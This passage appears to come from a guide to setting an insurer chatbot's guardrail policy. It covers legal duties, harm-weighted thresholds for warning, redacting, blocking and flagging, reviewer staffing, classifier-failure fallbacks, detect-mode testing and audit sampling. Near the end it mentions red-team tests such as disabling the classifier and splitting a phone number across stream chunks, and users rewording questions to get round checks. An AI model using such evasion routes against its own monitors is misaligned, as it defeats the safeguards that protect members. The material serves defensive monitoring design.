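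Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, a system counts as a companion only if it remembers users, asks unprompted questions about their emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. An assistant without memory doesn't fit this definition.

Article 48 is much broader. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, and exempts a customer-service bot only if it is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". The insurer can test whether its assistant is exempt by asking it for a poem. If it writes one, the exemption probably doesn't apply. The law forbids covered chatbots from producing certain outputs, including any that facilitate suicide or self-harm, unless the operator has established that the user is an adult. Each violation can cost up to $25,000. The insurer has its members' dates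 of birth, but a teenager may use a parent's login, so those records alone may not establish that the user is an adult.

The same law limits the use of health details that a user disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, passes on an example in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child. The insurer's assistant has the same problem with penicillin allergies, so it asks about allergies again whenever a user asks about a medicine.

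Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict content that users supplied. The duty doesn't apply to the insurer, because it has no European members and its own model wrote the withheld text. An operator that suspends accounts or removes users' posts in Europe would need to review the article closely.

None of these laws sets a classifier threshold, and they leave the insurer to decide how to handle most of its detections. They also change quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states this year, so the policy should include the date of its last legal check.

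### Severity, separability and who is at risk

A wrong dose or a harmful reply to a suicidal user can kill, and nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis. A wrong coverage statement usually causes a financial loss, which the insurer can often repair by honouring what its assistant told the member.

Wrongly telling a member that the plan doesn't cover a treatment is harder to correct than wrongly saying that it does. A member who is told that a cancer treatment isn't covered may delay it, and no claim will be filed that would reveal the mistake. In an emergency, the assistant gives a fixed reply that puts the emergency number before anything about cost, because someone with chest pain who asks whether the plan covers an ambulance needs to call one.

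The insurer can usually remove personal data without damaging the rest of the answer. It leaves the member's own details visible, because members may ask for things like their policy number. It masks any identifier that doesn't match the logged-in member or a dependant whose records the member may see. If an answer contains another person's diagnosis, or details of several people, the assistant has probably opened the wrong record. The policy then blocks the whole answer, because the parts without names may also be about someone else.

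Removing only the dose leaves "take {DOSE} every six hours", which is useless and invites the user to guess. The policy therefore removes the whole dosing instruction and adds a notice that it was removed, but it can keep the explanation of what the medicine does. A reply that encourages self-harm has no safe part to keep, so the policy replaces the whole reply.

A warning can help a member who asks about a dose, because the member can read it and check the number against the packet. It can't protect a person whose data leaks, and the insurer can't rely on it to protect a suicidal user.

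### Whether review can come in time

If all the detections went into one queue, the ten reviewers' 38% review rate and the costs set out earlier would make each flag cost 81.5 points for a harmful output and 0.5 for a harmless one:

expected cost of flagging = 0.5 + 81*p*

Flagging is better than allowing above 2.6% (0.5/19) but worse than warning above 4.2% (0.5/12). Within that narrow range, it saves at most about 0.1 points per output, so a single queue for everything is hardly worth having.

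The results change when the insurer separates the categories by how much time a reviewer has. A member who asks about a dose will probably take it tonight, so the policy doesn't rely on review for those answers. Reviewers have longer to correct a coverage statement, because the appointment may be three weeks away. Suppose a wrong coverage statement does 30 points of harm, a specialist who corrects it before the appointment prevents 90% of that, and specialists reach 95% of the flags in time. Each correct flag then prevents about 26 points of harm on average, and flagging is worth the handling effort when the probability that the statement is wrong is above about 2%. In the queue where reviewers reach only 38% of flags in time and a timely review prevents only half the harm, that threshold would be 8.8%.

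The reviewers have barely enough time for these priorities. Ten people have 4,200 minutes a day between them, and the alert budget leaves a fifth of that free, so 3,360 minutes are available for alerts.

| Work | Cases a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 440 | 3 | 1,320 |
| Sexual exploitation of children | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Blocked answers with other people's data | 40 | 3 | 120 |
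| Coverage statements | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Audits | 320 | 1 | 320 |

The other 1,990 coverage detections get a warning but no review. To choose the 1,500 for review, the insurer ranks cases by the probability of an error times the likely bill, and moves a case up if the appointment is soon.

Staffing to totals like these can leave urgent cases waiting dangerously long. One person on duty day and night could in theory handle 1,320 minutes of self-harm cases, since a day has 1,440, but would be busy 92% of the time. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady rate, gives an average wait of about 33 minutes with one person on duty and less than a minute with two. The insurer therefore needs two people on duty, who can work on coverage flags between urgent cases and set the flags aside when an urgent case arrives. Real cases may bunch at night, so the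 insurer should check the formula against its own logs.

### Combining actions

An output can receive more than one action. DataRobot's records, for instance, can list "report" and "block" together for one text. Adding a flag to another action makes sense when

*p* × harm that remains × share of it that review prevents > cost of handling

At a 38% review rate, with a timely review preventing half the harm, that share is 19%.

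| Existing action | Harm that remains | Add a flag when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | above 2.6% |
| Warn | 70 | above 3.8% |
| Redact | 20 | above 13.2% |
| Block | 2 | never, for this purpose |

Once the insurer can combine actions, a warning with a flag becomes cheaper than a flag alone at about 4.0%. Redacting and flagging together suits answers that mention another member. Redaction protects that person in this answer, and the flag lets a reviewer find out why the assistant had the data. The policy sends the privacy team one example of each recurring fault, because the team would learn nothing more from 50 flags about the same broken database query.

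Flagging a blocked answer has a different purpose, which is to let a reviewer release it if the block was a mistake. If a timely review recovers half of the 15 points lost to a needless block, it is worth the effort unless the answer is more than about 82% likely to be harmful.

### Thresholds

Drug doses are an example of how to turn the costs into rules. Software compares each dose with a reference list of labelled doses, and the insurer has people check a sample of the doses for each result of that comparison. The rates below are invented.

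| Result of the comparison | Answers that are wrong for the member | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|
| The dose matches the label | 5%, mostly because of age, illness or other medicines | Warn |
| The list has no matching entry | 20% | Redact |
| The dose exceeds the labelled maximum | 60% | Block |

At 5%, the penalty is 4.5 points for a warning and 6.7 for redaction. At 20%, it is 8.8 for redaction and 12.4 for blocking. At 60%, it is 7.2 for blocking and 14.4 for redaction. A dose that the lookup matches to the packet can still be wrong for someone with failing kidneys, and the notice should include this limitation.

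For replies to suicidal users, suppose the insurer counts a harmful reply as 1,000 points. Blocking is then better than allowing when the probability that a reply is harmful exceeds 1.5%. This low threshold will stop many harmless replies, so the policy reduces the effect of wrongly blocking one. The guardrail withholds the reply, the model is told to write a supportive one that leaves out methods, and the guardrail checks the new reply. The user sees a fixed message only if the second reply also fails the check. Either way, the user gets an answer and avoids the sudden coldness that worries Ni and Yang.

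### When the classifier fails

Suppose 0.1% of checks time out at random, leaving 1,000 outputs a day unchecked, about one of them harmful. Blocking all 1,000 would withhold about 999 harmless answers to stop one harmful one. Given the earlier costs, the insurer should let the unchecked outputs through.

Real failures are seldom so evenly spread. A one-hour outage would leave about 42,000 outputs unchecked, including 42 harmful ones. Long conversations also take longer to check, and may be the ones in which someone's distress has built up. Mistral AI rightly applies its setting for blocking on an error to each guardrail separately.

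When the classifier is down, the insurer can't sort answers by category, so it uses fixed rules. The assistant withholds an answer if it contains a drug name or an identifier that doesn't match the login, or if the member's messages contain words associated with self-harm. The member instead sees a fixed message with the insurer's phone number and the crisis line. All other answers go out with a notice that coverage statements need written confirmation. When the classifier recovers, it checks the delivered answers, and reviewers contact members where necessary.

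The insurer should base the timeout on measured check times, for example by setting it just above the time in which 99.9% of checks finish. Waiting ten seconds for a check that normally takes half a second gains very little.

### The finished policy

| Category | Action | Message to the member | Reviewer | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual exploitation of a child | Block, preserve and flag | "We can't show this answer." | Trained specialist | Open within one hour, then report as soon as reasonably possible |
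| Harmful reply to a suicidal user | Block, rewrite, check again and flag | A supportive reply, the 988 crisis line and an offer to talk to a person | Reviewer with crisis training | Five minutes |
| Acceptable reply to a suicidal user | Deliver with a referral and flag | The same crisis line and offer | Reviewer with crisis training | Five minutes |
| One identifier belonging to someone else | Redact, and flag one example of each fault | "We removed a detail that may belong to someone else." | Privacy team | One working day |
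| Another person's diagnosis, or details of several people | Block and flag | "We found a problem with this answer. Please call us." | Privacy team | Four hours |
| Dose that matches the label | Warn | "Other medicines or kidney problems can change this dose. Ask a pharmacist." | None, but a weekly sample | None |
| Dose the list can't confirm | Redact the instruction | "We left out a dose we couldn't confirm." | None, but a weekly sample | None |
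| Dose above the labelled maximum | Block | "An automatic check stopped this answer about a dose. A pharmacist can help." | None, but a weekly sample | None |
| Doubtful coverage statement | Warn, and flag the 1,500 with most at stake | "This isn't a coverage decision. Get written confirmation before you book or cancel care." | Claims specialist | Two working days, or before the appointment if that is sooner |
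| Question about emergency care | Replace with a fixed reply | "Call 911 now if this may be an emergency." | None | None |
| Classifier unavailable | Fixed rules decide whether to withhold or warn | "We couldn't check this answer." | Team on duty, after a late detection | One hour after recovery |

The message about coverage mentions cancelling care because members may be wrongly told that their care isn't covered. A warning only about confirming coverage before booking wouldn't help members who decide not to book after getting that answer.

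If a five-minute limit passes, the case goes to a supervisor, but the user already has the crisis line. The system should not tell the user that a person is reading the conversation unless one is.

### Testing without acting

Detect mode, which only logs, lets an operator tune a policy before releasing it. In an AWS example, a violence filter set to "HIGH" strength detects violence in a text with only low confidence. The record shows the detection with the action "NONE", so the operator can see that the filter would have blocked the text, lower the filter's strength and try again.

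The insurer runs the new policy in detect mode for two weeks and labels a sample from each band of scores to estimate how many answers each threshold would catch and how many of those would be harmless. But users still receive every harmful answer during this time, so detect mode is acceptable only where an older safeguard stays on or the harm is slight. The self-harm and child-protection rules have to be enforced from the first day.

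Detect mode also can't show how members react to a block, because they never see one. To find out, the insurer releases the policy to 1% of members, chosen by account so that nobody gets different rules from one message to the next. Over two weeks this produces about 1,530 detections, which is plenty for judging the coverage notice, but only about 62 of them are self-harm cases and one or two involve child exploitation.

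Scripted conversations have to fill that gap. If 300 varied conversations with simulated suicidal users produce no harmful replies, the failure rate on conversations like those is probably below 1%. Testers should also try to break the system by switching the classifier off, splitting a phone number across two pieces of a stream, and triggering every block to see what appears. In DataRobot's software, a block without a written message returns an empty string, so a member in trouble could get a blank reply.

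### Why random audits miss rare errors

Of the 989,060 outputs a day that the classifier doesn't identify as harmful, 50 are harmful. A random sample of 3,000 of these outputs would contain 0.15 harmful ones on average. The reviewers would need about nine days of their audit time to check the sample, and there is an 86% chance that it would contain no harmful outputs.

Finding no missed outputs in a sample of 3,000 shows very little. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, or 990 missed outputs a day, in which case the classifier would be catching 49% of the harm rather than 95%. To have a 95% chance of finding even one missed output, the insurer would have to read about 59,000 outputs, which would take the whole team two weeks.

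The reviewers' mistakes add to the problem. If they recognise 95% of harmless outputs, as assumed earlier, they would wrongly mark about 150 of the 3,000 as harmful. An insurer that accepted these verdicts without allowing for the errors would conclude that the service had a serious problem.

Sampling by score is much more efficient. Suppose the 1% of undetected outputs with the highest scores, about 9,890, contain 30 of the 50 harmful ones. If the insurer draws 2,700 of its 3,000 samples from that group, it finds about eight harmful outputs. Each sampled output represents about 3.7 in the group, so finding eight implies that about 30 were missed. Without this weighting, the insurer would greatly overestimate how common harm is. It draws the remaining 300 from the lower-scoring outputs, mainly to catch a large fault that nobody expected.

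A harmful output can score close to zero, as the Raine family alleges Adam's last photograph did, so the insurer needs ways to find such outputs without the score. It can pull conversations in which the member's message suggested self-harm but the reply triggered no detection, and answers that contain a drug name and a number but no recorded dose.

Coverage errors are unusual because the insurer can often identify them later. When it refuses a claim, it can search that member's chats for a statement that the plan would pay. Refused claims won't reveal chats that wrongly said the plan would not pay, so specialists have to check a sample of "no" answers directly.

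### What to measure after release

Overturned appeals are easy to misread as a measure of how many blocks are wrong. Suppose the policy blocks 5,000 answers, members appeal 50, and staff overturn 40. The 80% overturn rate likely overstates the error rate across all blocks, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and the count of 40 leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. If staff also read a random sample of 200 unappealed blocks and find 20 mistakes, the estimated total is about 535 wrong blocks, or nearly 11%.

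Reviewers need to read retries as well as count them, because a member who rewords the same question three times in a minute may be trying to get round the check or may just want an answer to an ordinary question about ibuprofen. A rise in calls to the phone line after a block is another sign that the block message didn't help.

For review times, the insurer should track the share of all flags that reviewers open within the limit, because an average leaves out the flags nobody opened. If reviewers open 90 of 100 urgent flags in two minutes and never open the other ten, the average is still two minutes.

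| Sign | Likely mistake | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Staff overturn many blocks in a random sample | The threshold is too low, or one removable detail causes the blocks | Raise the threshold, or redact |
| Members keep asking for what the policy removed | Redaction takes out the useful part | Leave the member's own details visible, or offer a pharmacist |
| Members book treatment without written confirmation | The coverage notice isn't working | Replace the statement with a link to request a decision |
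| Reviewers confirm the harm, but after the member has acted | Review comes too late | Block, redact or add staff |
| Reviewers dismiss nearly every flag in a category, and test cases show that they are paying attention | Precision is too low | Log the category, or add a better check |
| Reviewers uphold nearly every flag | Review adds little | Let software block, and audit a sample |
| Missed harmful outputs score just below the threshold | The threshold is too high | Lower it for that category |
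| Missed harmful outputs score near zero | The classifier can't recognise this harm | Add a rule or retrain, since a lower threshold won't help |
| Timeouts cluster in long conversations | The check is too slow for them | Shorten the text it reads, or allow more time |

The insurer should test one change at a time, in detect mode where that is safe, and keep the old threshold running alongside the new one. It should do the same whenever it replaces the chatbot's model, because a new model can make the guard less well calibrated.
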